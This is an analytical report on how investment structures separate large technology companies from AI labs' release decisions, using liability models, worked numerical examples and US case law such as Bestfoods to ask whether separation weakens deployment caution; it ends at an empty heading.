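# Investment structures that separate an investor from risky AI releases, and whether they weaken caution

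## How an investor is separated from a release decision

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, cost billions of dollars to build. Much of the money has come from large technology companies that neither own the developer nor decide what it releases. By January 2025, according to press reports and company statements, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. These figures appear in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer-protection agency. The agency ordered all five companies to supply information they had not made public.

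In such deals, the investor (the company that supplies money, computing power or technology and shares in the gains) is a separate legal entity from the lab (the company that builds the model and decides on its release). If the model harms someone, the victim will probably sue the lab first, and headlines will name the lab. How much of the damage reaches the investor depends on the terms of their deal. An old worry in law and economics is that people who do not bear the losses from an accident take less care to prevent it. For AI, that would mean earlier and less careful releases than if the investor had built the model under its own name.

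### The structures

The baseline for comparison is an in-house product, such as Google's Gemini. One company builds the model, tests it, picks the release date and sells it under its own brand. The same company takes the profit and faces any lawsuits and bad press.

A wholly owned subsidiary is legally separate from its parent, but the arrangement changes little else. When SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought his AI company xAI in February 2026, it kept xAI as a subsidiary instead of absorbing it. This keeps xAI's debts, contracts and legal liabilities separate from SpaceX's, according to Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026). SpaceX still owns all the shares, so it can replace xAI's managers and collect the profit.

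A minority stake is a holding of less than half of a company's equity, often without votes or a board seat. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, according to press reports that the FTC staff cite. The labs in the study also had to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's cloud services, so the investor gets that money back as revenue whether or not the shares pay off.

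In a capped-profit company, investors can receive no more than a fixed multiple of what they put in. OpenAI (2019) introduced the term for a partnership set up under its nonprofit parent. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. TechCrunch calculated that someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after $1 billion in returns. Investors with a cap that high still have reason to want ordinary commercial success. The control rules probably mattered more. The nonprofit's board governed the partnership, only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake, and those members could not vote where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI released ChatGPT under this structure. It dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring, which left Microsoft with 27% of the company, according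 to *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*.

A spin-out is a separate company formed from a larger company's people, technology or business, with or without its funding. The parent may keep four-fifths of the shares and a long supply contract, which makes the spin-out close to a subsidiary, or it may keep no shares or contracts at all.

The newest structure is the licence-and-hire deal, in which a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leaders without buying the company. Lawyers also call it a "reverse acquihire" or a "pracquisition". Microsoft set the pattern in March 2024 with Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi. According to Fridman's *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (2026), nearly all of Inflection's seventy employees left for Microsoft, which paid the start-up $620 million for a licence and another $30 million for an agreement not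 to sue. Inflection continued under new managers, who switched to selling its technology to businesses. Hutchinson's *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (2026) argues that the licence fee in these deals mainly buys off legal claims by the start-up's investors, since the larger company wants the people. Amazon, Google (with the chatbot company Character.AI), Meta and Nvidia have made similar deals.

A licence-and-hire deal separates the hiring company only from the product left behind at the start-up, even if the people it hired designed and released that product before they moved. Whatever they build next is the company's own in-house product, with no separation.

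Some real deals combine these types. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies labelled training data, and hired Scale's chief executive as part of the deal.

### Four links between investor and release

Four links can tie an investor to what a lab releases: money, control, legal liability and reputation. Money includes share value, licence fees, revenue shares and cloud bills, and the sums can be large even without ownership of the lab. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, put Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI at $10 billion for a single quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Control is the power to affect what the lab releases and when, through votes, board seats, vetoes or a contractual right to be consulted. Legal liability is the chance that a court makes the investor pay for harm. Reputation is the investor's standing with customers, staff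 and regulators. The reputational pass-through is the share of a scandal's reputational damage that reaches the investor despite the separation.

The table shows the usual position under each structure, though a particular contract can change any entry. Under every structure, the investor remains responsible for its own acts.

| Structure | Money | Control | Legal liability | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
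| In-house product | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Wholly owned subsidiary | Keeps | Keeps | Weakens | Keeps, or weakens if the brands differ |
| Minority stake | Weakens on the shares; cloud revenue may make up for it | Weakens, or cuts if there are no votes or consultation rights | Weakens | Weakens |
| Capped-profit company | Keeps up to the cap, cuts above it | Weakens; in OpenAI's 2019 design the nonprofit's board was in charge | Weakens | Weakens |
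| Spin-out | Depends on the shares and contracts kept | Depends on the shares and contracts kept | Weakens for later releases | Weakens, probably more with time |
| Licence-and-hire deal (the start-up's own product) | Cuts, unless the hirer also buys shares | Cuts | Cuts, except for the hirer's own conduct | Weakens |

An investor can have some of these links to a release without having the others. The FTC staff found at least one partnership in which the investor's executives could consult with or advise the lab, and at least one that gave the investor advance notice of important decisions. Venture capitalists typically go further and write vetoes over certain decisions into their share contracts, according to research that Hutchinson quotes. So an investor can draw revenue from a model, hear about its launch early and hold a veto over some of the lab's choices while the public sees only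 the lab's name on the product. It is much less clear how often investors use such powers. The FTC staff reported that use varied, but the published study redacts most of the details, so it does not establish that any investor ever changed a release date.

Contracts also partly determine how closely an investor's reputation is tied to the lab's. Some of the agreements in the study gave investors rights to "brand association" with the lab. An investor may well want this while things are going well, but the association makes it harder for the investor to distance itself from the lab later.

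SpaceX's subsidiary structure keeps xAI's liabilities away from the parent, but the two companies' branding now ties them more closely together. Five months after the merger, xAI renamed itself SpaceXAI, as Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). By December, New Mexico had sued SpaceX, xAI, X and Musk, alleging that the Grok chatbot made sexual images of real children, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk* (2026). The complaint is only an allegation, and the subsidiary structure may still protect SpaceX from liability, but SpaceX has been named in both the lawsuit and the news coverage.

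### Who pays for harm

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. Suppose an investor puts $1 billion into a lab that has $3 billion in assets and no insurance, and the lab's model causes $10 billion of harm. The lab pays out its $3 billion and fails, the investor loses its $1 billion, and the victims are not compensated for the other $7 billion.

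A lab in that position is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause, so its victims will look for someone richer to sue. *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2003) describes the two ways the US Supreme Court set out in 1998 for holding a parent company liable, in a case about the cost of cleaning up industrial waste from a subsidiary's chemical plant.

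One way an investor can become liable is through veil piercing, in which a court makes shareholders pay a company's debts because the company was a sham or they abused it. Owning all the shares is not enough by itself to justify this.

The other is direct liability, which attaches to what the investor or parent did itself. The law firm Venable (1998) explained that, under the environmental statute in the 1998 case, a parent is liable if it manages, directs or conducts the activities that lead to the leakage or disposal of waste. Mondaq's *Environmental Law Bulletin* adds that running the subsidiary in a general way is not enough. The ruling concerned one statute, so it applies to AI labs only by analogy, but it suggests that an investor that only helps choose a lab's directors is much safer from liability than one whose engineers decide which safety tests to skip.

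Because of this distinction, an investor that takes an active part in a lab's safety decisions, even with good intentions, may take on legal risk that a passive investor avoids.

### What counts as caution

Deployment caution means the observable care a lab takes before releasing a model. This includes testing the model for dangerous abilities, letting outsiders examine it before launch, opening it to a few users before the general public, and delaying or cancelling the release, for example because of test results. The definition excludes motives and public statements because every lab says it cares about safety and outsiders can't check how sincere it is.

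These signs are imperfect. A delay may come from a shortage of chips, and an outside review may be shallow. The worst problem is that a lab that quietly drops a dangerous product often leaves no public trace, so any count of shelved models will be too low. Caution also differs from safety, because whether a lab has an accident depends partly on luck.

### Motive and effect

Most of these structures have documented motives unrelated to escaping blame. OpenAI said it needed to raise billions of dollars and offer staff something like start-up equity. For licence-and-hire deals, Hutchinson and Fridman both stress the motive of avoiding merger control. US law requires companies to notify regulators of large acquisitions and then wait, usually for up to thirty days. A deal in which nobody formally buys a company appears to escape that duty. These deals also appeal to companies because they are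 quick and help them compete for scarce researchers. Tax was one motive for the older "acquihires", in which the buyer did purchase the start-up, because engineers could treat payment for their shares as capital gains instead of salary.

The plainest mention of liability as a motive concerns the most ordinary structure, the subsidiary. A corporate lawyer told Reuters that shielding shareholders from liability is "a key reason" to buy a business through one. But the same report says SpaceX's acquisition of xAI also let xAI's shareholders defer tax and let the company avoid repaying billions of dollars of debt. SpaceX did not comment, and TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) warns that outside knowledge of the deal's structure is indirect or speculative.

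The effect of a structure matters more to caution than the motive for choosing it. An investor that accepts non-voting shares to avoid objections from competition regulators is as protected from lawsuits as one that accepts them because it fears lawsuits. But the motive does affect how to interpret the evidence. If companies deliberately separated their riskiest projects, a series of bad releases from separate labs might reflect the projects rather than the separation. If they chose the structure for antitrust or tax reasons, comparing those labs' releases with in-house products is somewhat fairer.

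### The hypothesis and its main rival

The hypothesis is that separating an investor from release decisions makes those decisions less cautious. An investor that collects revenue from a release, but expects to bear little of the harm from any lawsuit or scandal, has less reason to pay for more testing or accept a delay. A lab that depends on that investor's money and computing power will find it hard to insist on either.

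The main rival account holds that a young lab is at least as careful as a large company would be, because its whole business is at stake. Google can survive a chatbot scandal, but a firm with one product and one brand might not, because it would lose most of its franchise value, the future profit that depends on the trust of customers, regulators and staff. On this view, separation gives the decision to the party with the most to lose. But the same lab may also have the most to gain from being first, and a lab that is running out of money has little franchise value left to protect. Both accounts could be right about different harms. The lab may guard against scandals that would lose it customers but neglect disasters too large for it to pay for.

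Each kind of evidence can test a different part of this question. Economic models show which assumptions favour which account, but not how large the effect is in practice. Statutes and judgments show how much liability an investor sheds, though managers may act on a mistaken idea of the law. Psychological experiments can isolate whether people behave worse when someone else carries out the decision and takes the blame, but they usually involve small sums and strangers. Statistical studies of firms measure real pollution, injuries and profits, in industries that may not resemble AI. Case histories from drug companies and banks show in detail how a separation worked under strain, but people tend to write histories of the cases that went wrong. Only court and company records on AI deal with the labs themselves, and they cover a handful of firms that differ in many ways besides who owns them.

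## What economic models predict about caution

Economic models of accidents start with a firm that weighs the cost of taking care now against a higher chance of having to pay for an accident later. A firm that had to pay for all the harm it caused would keep spending on care until the next dollar prevented less than a dollar of expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability). That level of spending is also best for society. But when an investor funds a separate lab, there may be some harm that neither has to pay for, and economists have worked out how each would then behave.

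### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a firm can't lose more than it has. An injurer with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything.

Let x be the money spent on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm. The socially best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h, but a firm whose assets y are smaller than h minimizes x + p(x)y. Each dollar of care saves the firm less than it saves society, so the firm spends too little on care, and a firm with very few assets spends nothing. A firm that can't cover the harm may also enter a business it should have stayed out of. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

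Suppose a new AI model is ready for release, and further testing would cost $40 million and cut the chance of a disaster from 5% to 1% (all figures here are invented). The disaster would do $2,000 million of harm to other people, so testing would prevent 0.04 × $2,000 million = $80 million of expected harm. That is more than the testing costs, so society would benefit from it.

If a famous company built the model in-house, a disaster would cost it the 2,000 in damages and another 800 in lost reputation. Testing would save it an expected 0.04 × 2,800 = 112, which is more than testing costs, so it would test. A separate lab can lose only what it is worth, meaning everything its owners would lose if it failed, including its franchise value. If the lab were worth 500, testing would save it an expected 0.04 × 500 = 20, which is less than testing costs, so it would release the model untested.

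| Who decides | Loss in a disaster | Testing saves | Testing costs | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous company, in-house | 2,800 | 112 | 40 | Tests |
| Separate lab worth 500 | 500 | 20 | 40 | Releases |
| Separate lab worth 1,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 40 | Break-even |
| Separate lab worth 1,500 | 1,500 | 60 | 40 | Tests |

The lab whose value is 1,500 chooses to test even though it couldn't pay for the whole disaster. Testing costs little here relative to the harm it prevents, so a lab has reason to test if its value is at least half the harm at stake. Separation therefore leads to a careless release only when the lab has too little to lose, and that threshold depends on how much precautions cost.

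These figures apply under strict liability, where a firm pays for any disaster it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took proper care owes nothing, and Shavell showed that this gives poor firms a stronger reason to be careful. If courts counted the extra testing as proper care, a lab that tested would spend 40 and owe nothing, while a lab that didn't would face a 5% chance of losing everything. The level of assets at which testing breaks even would fall from 1,000 to 800. The negligence rule helps only if courts can judge what counts as adequate testing of an AI model.

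Insurance does not solve the problem on its own. If the injurer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses it would never have borne, so it has good reason not to buy the cover. A government could require insurance or a minimum level of assets. According to *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can see how careful the firm is and to reduce it when they can't. Either requirement may also keep out some small firms that ought to be in business.

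### When a poor firm takes too much care

Later models complicated Shavell's result. In 1990 the economist T. Randolph Beard noticed that victims can't collect money a firm has already spent on care. If the lab worth 500 spends 40 on testing, it has only 460 left to lose in a disaster, so the victims have in effect paid for the tests. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) calls this an implicit subsidy. It shows that as a firm's assets grow, its care can go from too little to too much, and settles at the right level only once the firm can pay for both its care and all the harm it might cause.

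For rare disasters the subsidy is tiny, because the lab benefits from it only if the disaster happens. In the example it is 1% of 40, or 0.4, which moves the break-even from 1,000 to 990. Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, doubted that the subsidy exists in a firm funded entirely by shareholders. A firm run for its shareholders would pay out spare cash as dividends rather than leave it where victims could take it, so the shareholders would lose any money spent on care whether or not a disaster happens.

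Another result in this literature matters more for AI, and it depends on whether a precaution makes an accident less likely or less severe. *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) gives the example of a shipowner who can buy better navigation equipment or lifeboats. If a wreck would bankrupt the owner with or without lifeboats, they would save the owner no money, so the owner buys none. The owner may then spend more than the ideal amount on navigation, because a wreck without lifeboats is so costly.

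Testing before release mostly makes a disaster less likely, as navigation equipment does. Opening a model to a few users first partly limits the harm, as lifeboats do, because a faulty model reaches fewer people. A lab that any disaster would bankrupt, large or small, might therefore test thoroughly and still release to everyone at once. Someone who judged its caution by its test reports alone would overlook the risk of that wide release.

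### What a 49% investor would choose

Suppose an investor that owns 49% of the lab worth 500 makes the decision instead. It bears 49% of the cost of testing, or 19.6, and through its shares gets 49% of the lab's saving of 20, or 9.8. If nothing else affected the investor, it would release the model, just as the lab would. An investor of any size would make the same choice, because it bears the same percentage of the cost as it gets of the saving.

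Reputation can change its mind. Let t be the reputational pass-through, as a fraction of the 800. Testing then saves the investor another 0.04 × 800 × t = 32t. It favours testing if

9.8 + 32t > 19.6,

which means t must be above about 0.31. If the public would blame the investor even a third as much as it would have blamed an in-house developer, the investor wants the tests.

With a 10% stake, the investor would bear only 4 of the cost, and the threshold would drop to about 0.06. So a small shareholder with a famous name could be keener on testing than a large one, because the lab's other owners pay for most of it. But the small shareholder would have less power to insist on it, and the public would probably connect it less closely with the lab.

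Cloud contracts have the opposite effect. If testing delays the launch and costs the investor 10 in profit from selling computing power to the lab, the threshold doubles to about 0.62. If the delay costs the investor more than 22.2, it opposes testing even when it would bear the full cost of the scandal. A minority investor's attitude to caution may therefore depend more on its supply contract than on its shares.

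### Making shareholders pay

The most direct remedy would be to remove limited liability for accidents. Hansmann and Kraakman argued in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) that shareholders should pay whatever the company can't, each in proportion to its holding. A tort is a civil wrong, such as injuring someone through carelessness. The proposal would keep limited liability for ordinary business debts, because a bank can refuse to lend or charge more interest, while people hurt in an accident never agreed to take the risk.

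The analysis starts with a company that has a single shareholder, usually another company. Limited liability gives that parent company a reason to spend too little on precautions. It also draws too much money into hazardous industries, because a project can be profitable for its owner even when its net value to society is negative. Borrowing makes both problems worse, because secured lenders are paid before accident victims.

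Under this rule, if a disaster happens, the lab pays its 500 and the 49% investor owes 49% of the remaining 1,500, or 735. The investor also loses its stake of 245, for a total loss of 980. Testing now saves it an expected 0.04 × 980 = 39.2 and costs it 19.6, so it favours testing even if a disaster wouldn't hurt its reputation.

Two law professors soon replied, as Hansmann and Kraakman recount in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*. Joseph Grundfest argued that capital markets would defeat the rule, and Janet Cooper Alexander raised procedural objections. Collecting from the shareholders of a large public company could take thousands of lawsuits. Both objections look weaker for an AI lab with a few very large investors, who are easy to find and can pay. But Hansmann and Kraakman had conceded that a rich parent company might respond to the rule by selling the company to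 an owner with few other assets. They claimed only that defenders of limited liability now had to justify it, because the choice depended on facts that nobody had yet measured well.

In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki proposes making whoever controls the company liable instead, which would usually take a single lawsuit. An AI investor with 49% of the shares and no control would owe 735 under the proportional rule and nothing under LoPucki's. A rule based on control would put the cost on the people making the decision, but it would also reward investors for staying out of the lab's safety decisions.

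Owners may also avoid liability by taking a firm's early profits and closing it before claims arrive. Mason and Swanson (1996), in *Long-term Liability and the Choice of Liquidation*, modelled a firm whose product does harm years later and found that, in some conditions, this is the owners' best choice. Hansmann and Kraakman noted that US state law commonly lets victims pursue former shareholders for three to five years after a company dissolves. Some harms take longer than that to appear. A licence-and-hire deal could have a similar result even if nobody plans it. If the start-up passes the licence fee on to its investors, it may have little left when someone sues over its old product.

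### Would a company separate on purpose?

Van 't Veld and colleagues thought that competition would force companies to move all their dangerous work into small firms to take advantage of limited liability. They gave examples from 1990, when the United States was about to remove the limits on liability for oil spills. Some shippers prepared to split their fleets into companies that each owned one ship. A Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea and take on the liability, for at least ten cents a barrel.

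Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, showed why a company might hire another firm to do hazardous work. In his model, a firm can do a hazardous job itself or hire a supplier worth 500, and an accident causes 1,000 in harm. If the firm does the job, careful work is more profitable and brings in 79. If the supplier does it, careless work is more profitable and brings the two firms a combined 86, so the firm hires the supplier. The combined profit is higher because victims bear about half the harm from any accident.

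Brooks then let q be the chance that a court makes the hiring firm pay what the supplier can't. Joint profit falls to 86 − 10q, and once q is above 0.7 the firm earns more by keeping the work in-house. If the harm doubles to 2,000, the threshold falls to about 0.57. Greater potential harm makes separation less attractive to a company that thinks courts may hold it liable anyway, because it would be paying for a careless supplier's accidents. Consistent with this, the large oil companies shipped more of their own oil in US waters after the liability rules tightened.

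An AI investor faces a similar choice. If the chance of being sued for the lab's debts is small, the investor may be happy to stay separate and accept a less careful lab. A large chance gives it a reason to take over the work or find a lab that can pay for its own mistakes.

### Making lenders pay

A government might also make a firm's lenders pay any damages the firm leaves unpaid. Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, found that this can make accidents more frequent.

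*Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability* (Boyer and Laffont, 1995) explains why a firm's owner takes less care when the lender may have to compensate accident victims. The lender charges for that risk but can collect only if there is no accident, since a big one leaves the firm with nothing. The charge therefore reduces what the owner earns without an accident but doesn't change what the owner has after one, so the owner gains less from avoiding it.

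In the testing example, a lab worth 1,005 has just enough to lose to make testing worthwhile. Suppose a new rule makes its lender cover the other 995 of harm. Even if the lender expects the lab to test, it charges about 10 for taking on a 1% chance of paying 995. That charge leaves the lab's owners with only about 995 to lose, so testing now saves them 39.8 on average but costs 40, and they stop testing. If the lender suspects the lab will skip the tests, it charges more, and labs worth up to 1,050 may stop too.

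This affects only labs very close to breaking even, and the victims are still paid in full. Pitchford concluded that the best approach is either to make the lender liable for part of the harm or to require owners to put in a minimum amount of their own money.

The result depends on the lender being unable to see how careful the firm is. Boyer and Laffont showed that if the lender can see both the firm's care and its profits, full lender liability leads to the right amount of care and lending, because the lender makes testing a condition of the loan. They also objected that Pitchford took the owner's wealth as given, when a liable lender could look for richer borrowers. In a reply to critics under the same title, Pitchford (2001) accepted that deep pockets and a creditor's bargaining power weaken the perverse effect.

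Large technology companies resemble the informed lender in Boyer and Laffont's model more than the uninformed lender in Pitchford's. They employ people who can understand a safety evaluation, and at least one of these companies has had advance notice of a lab's important decisions. If such an investor had to pay for harm that the lab couldn't cover, it could demand safety evaluations.

### What a profit cap does

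Limited liability cuts off an investor's losses. A profit cap cuts off its gains, which can make gambling less attractive.

Suppose a lab's investors can choose between two plans. The safe plan pays them $15 billion for certain. The risky plan has equal chances of paying $40 billion or nothing, so it is worth $20 billion on average, and investors who care only about the average choose it. If their returns are capped at $20 billion, the risky plan pays $20 billion or nothing, which is worth $10 billion on average, and they switch to the safe plan.

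A cap of 50 has no effect, because neither plan ever pays that much. A cap of 35 reduces what investors receive in the good outcome, but the risky plan is still worth 17.5 to them, so they still choose it. Only a cap below 30 changes their decision. OpenAI's first cap, at 100 times the investment, would have changed investors' choices only if they were considering returns that large.

Even a low cap on returns discourages only bets in which investors might lose their own money, and does nothing about harm to other people. If rushing a release pays investors 18 for certain and waiting pays 15, they will still prefer to rush under a cap of 20, however much it harms the public. A cap set as a fixed multiple of the investment can even encourage rushing, because the same sum is worth more if it arrives sooner.

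### Would AI companies be judgment-proof?

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI developers could survive a sudden liability of about $20 billion. He chose that figure because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could pay. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't, though Anthropic might be able to raise the money from investors. xAI looked more likely to survive than its revenue suggested, because of Elon Musk's wealth and a large supercomputer.

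OpenAI was the unclear case, because after a disaster its backers might put in more money or might all try to sell at once. Investors valued it at $300 billion in March 2025, but it had reportedly lost $5 billion the year before, and most of what it owned was software and the knowledge of its staff.

These valuations date from mid-2025, and individual firms have changed a good deal since. The $20 billion figure describes the insurance market and has no connection to how much damage an AI system could do. Far fewer companies could pay for $500 billion in damage, and some harms would be too large for any firm to cover. If the harm exceeded what an in-house developer could pay, it too would be judgment-proof and would test too little, although it would still have more to lose than a small lab.

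Trout had argued that judgment-proofness was the industry's main problem and expected to find the same again, but he changed his mind. He asks readers to imagine that OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times in case of an accident, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently. This argument appeals to intuition, and Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not fund the research. But he fairly criticizes the basic model for counting only the assets a firm has today and leaving out its future profits.

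Future profits may give a lab's owners a strong financial reason to avoid a disaster even if the lab could not compensate the victims. If a disaster destroyed a lab valued at $300 billion, victims might recover little from its software and departing staff, but the owners would still lose the $300 billion.

### Embarrassment and catastrophe

The testing example assumes that the famous company's managers weigh its 800 of reputational loss like any other cost. This assumption is more plausible for some harms than for others.

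Trout argues that competition gives developers a good reason to fix frequent, visible faults, such as a chatbot insulting customers or inventing facts, because a more reliable product sells better. When these faults occur, users complain, journalists write about them and buyers try a rival. This incentive is weaker for rare catastrophes. A lab that cuts the yearly chance of one from 5% to 1% has no visible improvement to show customers, since most years would have passed without a catastrophe anyway. If one does happen, the public may turn against the whole industry, so the lab responsible bears only part of the reputational damage.

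The lab worth 500 could easily guard against scandals but not disasters. Suppose a content filter costs 10 and cuts the chance of an embarrassing scandal from 30% to 10%, and the scandal would cost the lab 100 in lost customers. The filter saves the lab 20 on average, so the lab buys it but still skips the disaster tests, which would save it 20 and cost 40. Its products would look well behaved while it neglected the larger danger.

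As evidence of this neglect, Trout cites press reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or finished them after release. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. This evidence fits the prediction but doesn't show how common the neglect is, because the press reports cover a few releases and the survey measures opinions, not what labs spend.

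The distinction also affects what a comparison between companies can show. A famous company may be slow to release a chatbot because it fears ridicule. If it then funds a separate lab that releases one quickly, the separation has probably weakened caution about embarrassment. This doesn't show that it has weakened caution about catastrophe, because fear of ridicule may never have protected anyone from that.

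### The cost of delay

Testing also takes time, and the example has so far assumed that delay costs the developer nothing. Trout thinks racing and the struggle to survive distort AI companies' choices at least as much as a shortage of assets does. Testing saves the in-house developer 112 and costs it 40, so it will still test if the delay costs it up to 72 in lost business. The separate lab worth 1,500 will test only if the delay costs it no more than 20. As competition makes delay more costly, the separate lab stops testing first. Once delay costs each of them more than 72, neither tests, and the ownership structure makes no difference.

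Racing also weakens the argument that a lab will be careful because its whole business is at stake. A start-up can lose its whole business by falling behind as well as through a disaster. If testing lowers the chance of disaster by four percentage points but the delay raises the chance of commercial failure by five, the owners lose by testing, whether the lab is worth $500 million or $300 billion. A large company with other sources of income could fall behind in AI and survive, so waiting is less risky for it.

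## What statutes and judgments let an investor shed

The chance that a court makes an investor pay for a lab's accident, which is an input in the economic models, depends on which claims the victims can bring and what the investor did before the release. In the United States, most of these claims come from court decisions, so the tests vary by state. Lawyers often start from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and practising lawyers.

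### Abusing the company

To pierce the veil between a company and its owner, victims must show that the owner abused the company, but they needn't show that the owner caused the accident. A bill in the Ohio Legislature on claims by public bodies sets out a typical test. The owner must have controlled the company so fully that it had "no separate mind, will, or existence of its own", and must have caused a loss by using that control for a fraud or another unlawful act. Some states allow veil piercing for complete domination without fraud, for example where a parent mixed the two companies' accounts, according to FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA*. The same guide quotes a complaint that veil piercing, like lightning, is "rare, severe, and unprincipled".

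Even sole owners usually escape liability for what their companies do. CPC International, the parent in the 1998 Supreme Court case on industrial waste, owned every share of Ott Chemical and put its own officials in senior posts there. The appeals court still refused to pierce the corporate veil, because the two companies had kept separate identities and CPC had not used Ott to commit fraud. An investor with 27% or 49% of an AI lab, and perhaps no votes, has much less control than CPC had. Courts also consider whether the owners gave the company too little money for its line of business, but a lab that has raised billions will rarely look like a sham, even if a disaster could bankrupt it.

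### Running the dangerous activity

An investor faces more legal risk from its own conduct than from owning shares. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the trial judge had held CPC, later renamed Bestfoods, liable for pollution at Ott's plant, mostly because CPC owned Ott and CPC's people helped run it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning. Under its opinion, published by FindLaw, CPC was directly liable only if it had run the plant itself, not just the company that owned it.

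An investor's executive can therefore sit on a lab's board at little risk to the investor. Courts presume that someone who holds posts at both a parent company and its subsidiary acts for the subsidiary when making the subsidiary's decisions. The presumption weakens as the conduct departs from normal corporate behaviour, and it is weakest when a shared director acts against the subsidiary's interests to benefit the parent. By analogy, an investor's executive who voted for a launch would normally be presumed to be acting for the lab. That might change if the launch hurt the lab and mainly filled a gap in the investor's own products.

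The Court also treated monitoring a subsidiary's performance, supervising its budget and setting its general policies as a normal part of investing. Orders from someone who works only for the parent are riskier for the parent. CPC's environmental affairs director, G.R.D. Williams, held no post at Ott, but the trial judge had found that he issued directives about how Ott should respond to regulators. The justices sent the case back for a closer look at his role. Cannon and Michaels describe a milder role, in which he asked Ott to keep him informed of pollution-control problems, wanted copies of its correspondence and gave it advice. The trial court eventually decided that his involvement was normal oversight and that CPC was not liable.

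Generous funding does not protect a parent that also supervises its subsidiary's waste disposal. In a footnote, the Court quoted the example of a parent that does so every day and should be liable for the waste, even though it observes every corporate formality and gives the subsidiary enough capital.

Before 1998, a few courts had held companies liable just because they could control a subsidiary's waste decisions. The Supreme Court ended that in *Bestfoods*, which should reassure an AI investor with a veto it never uses. But Hopkins (1999), in *United States v. Bestfoods*, objected that the Court had not defined which activities amount to running a plant. The problem is worse for AI because large companies have funded frontier labs for only a few years, so a judge would find few accepted norms of oversight to compare an investor's conduct with.

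*Bestfoods* also concerned a statute under which operators pay for pollution even if they were careful. People harmed by an AI model would often have to prove negligence, and in those cases a parent's budget decisions can matter more. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007), the families of two workers killed in an Illinois refinery fire alleged that the parent company had forced cuts to training and maintenance. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a parent is not liable for ordinary budget oversight but can be liable if it imposes a budget strategy through its own specific orders and disregards the subsidiary's interests. An investor that ordered a lab to cut its testing budget and launch by a certain date would risk liability under that rule.

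### Taking on safety work

Under the rule on negligent undertaking, a company that takes on safety work for another must do it with reasonable care. When it is careless and someone suffers physical harm, it is liable under the Restatement if its carelessness increased the danger, if it had taken over a duty that the other company owed the victim, or if somebody relied on its work.

Suppose an investor's engineers test a lab's model and carelessly miss a dangerous ability that later harms people. If the lab had cancelled its own tests because the investor was running them, the victims could cite that reliance in a claim against the investor. Their claim would be much weaker if the lab had run a full set of tests anyway and the investor had only given a second opinion.

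Courts have not treated every interest in safety as an undertaking. In *Muniz v. National Can* (1984), a federal appeals court refused to hold a parent company liable to a worker at its subsidiary's factory, because the parent had offered only general safety guidance and left the subsidiary in charge. An investor can be liable for an undertaking without holding a majority stake. Nevada's supreme court upheld such a verdict against Dow Chemical over implants sold by a company it half owned.

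### Helping, supplying and lending a name

A company can also be liable for aiding and abetting if it knows that another party is breaching a duty and gives that party substantial help or encouragement. The US Supreme Court read this rule narrowly in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a case under an anti-terrorism statute. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued social media companies that the group had used. The Court ruled against them because the companies had provided the same services to everyone and had not consciously taken part in the attack. Selling cloud computing to a lab on ordinary terms would probably be safe for the same reason. An investor would be at greater risk of liability if it knew a model had failed its safety tests and supplied extra computing power so that the lab could release it anyway.

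The maker of a defective component is liable for injuries the defect causes. The supplier of a sound component can also be liable if it substantially helps build the component into a product in a way that makes the product defective. So a company that supplies a lab with a model or software is safer if it stays out of the design of the finished product. *From Dolls to Downloads* (Johnson, 2025) reports that a court let a claim of this kind proceed against Google over Character.AI's chatbot, but that most rulings on digital products have only allowed claims to continue, without deciding that a company must pay.

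Under the apparent-manufacturer rule, a company that sells someone else's product as its own is liable as if it had made it. A technology company that puts its brand on a lab's chatbot could therefore be liable for the lab's mistakes. A company that only licenses its trademark is usually not liable unless it takes a substantial part in designing, making or distributing the product. The rule gives a cautious investor a legal reason, as well as a reputational one, to keep its name off a lab's products.

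### Spin-outs that can't pay

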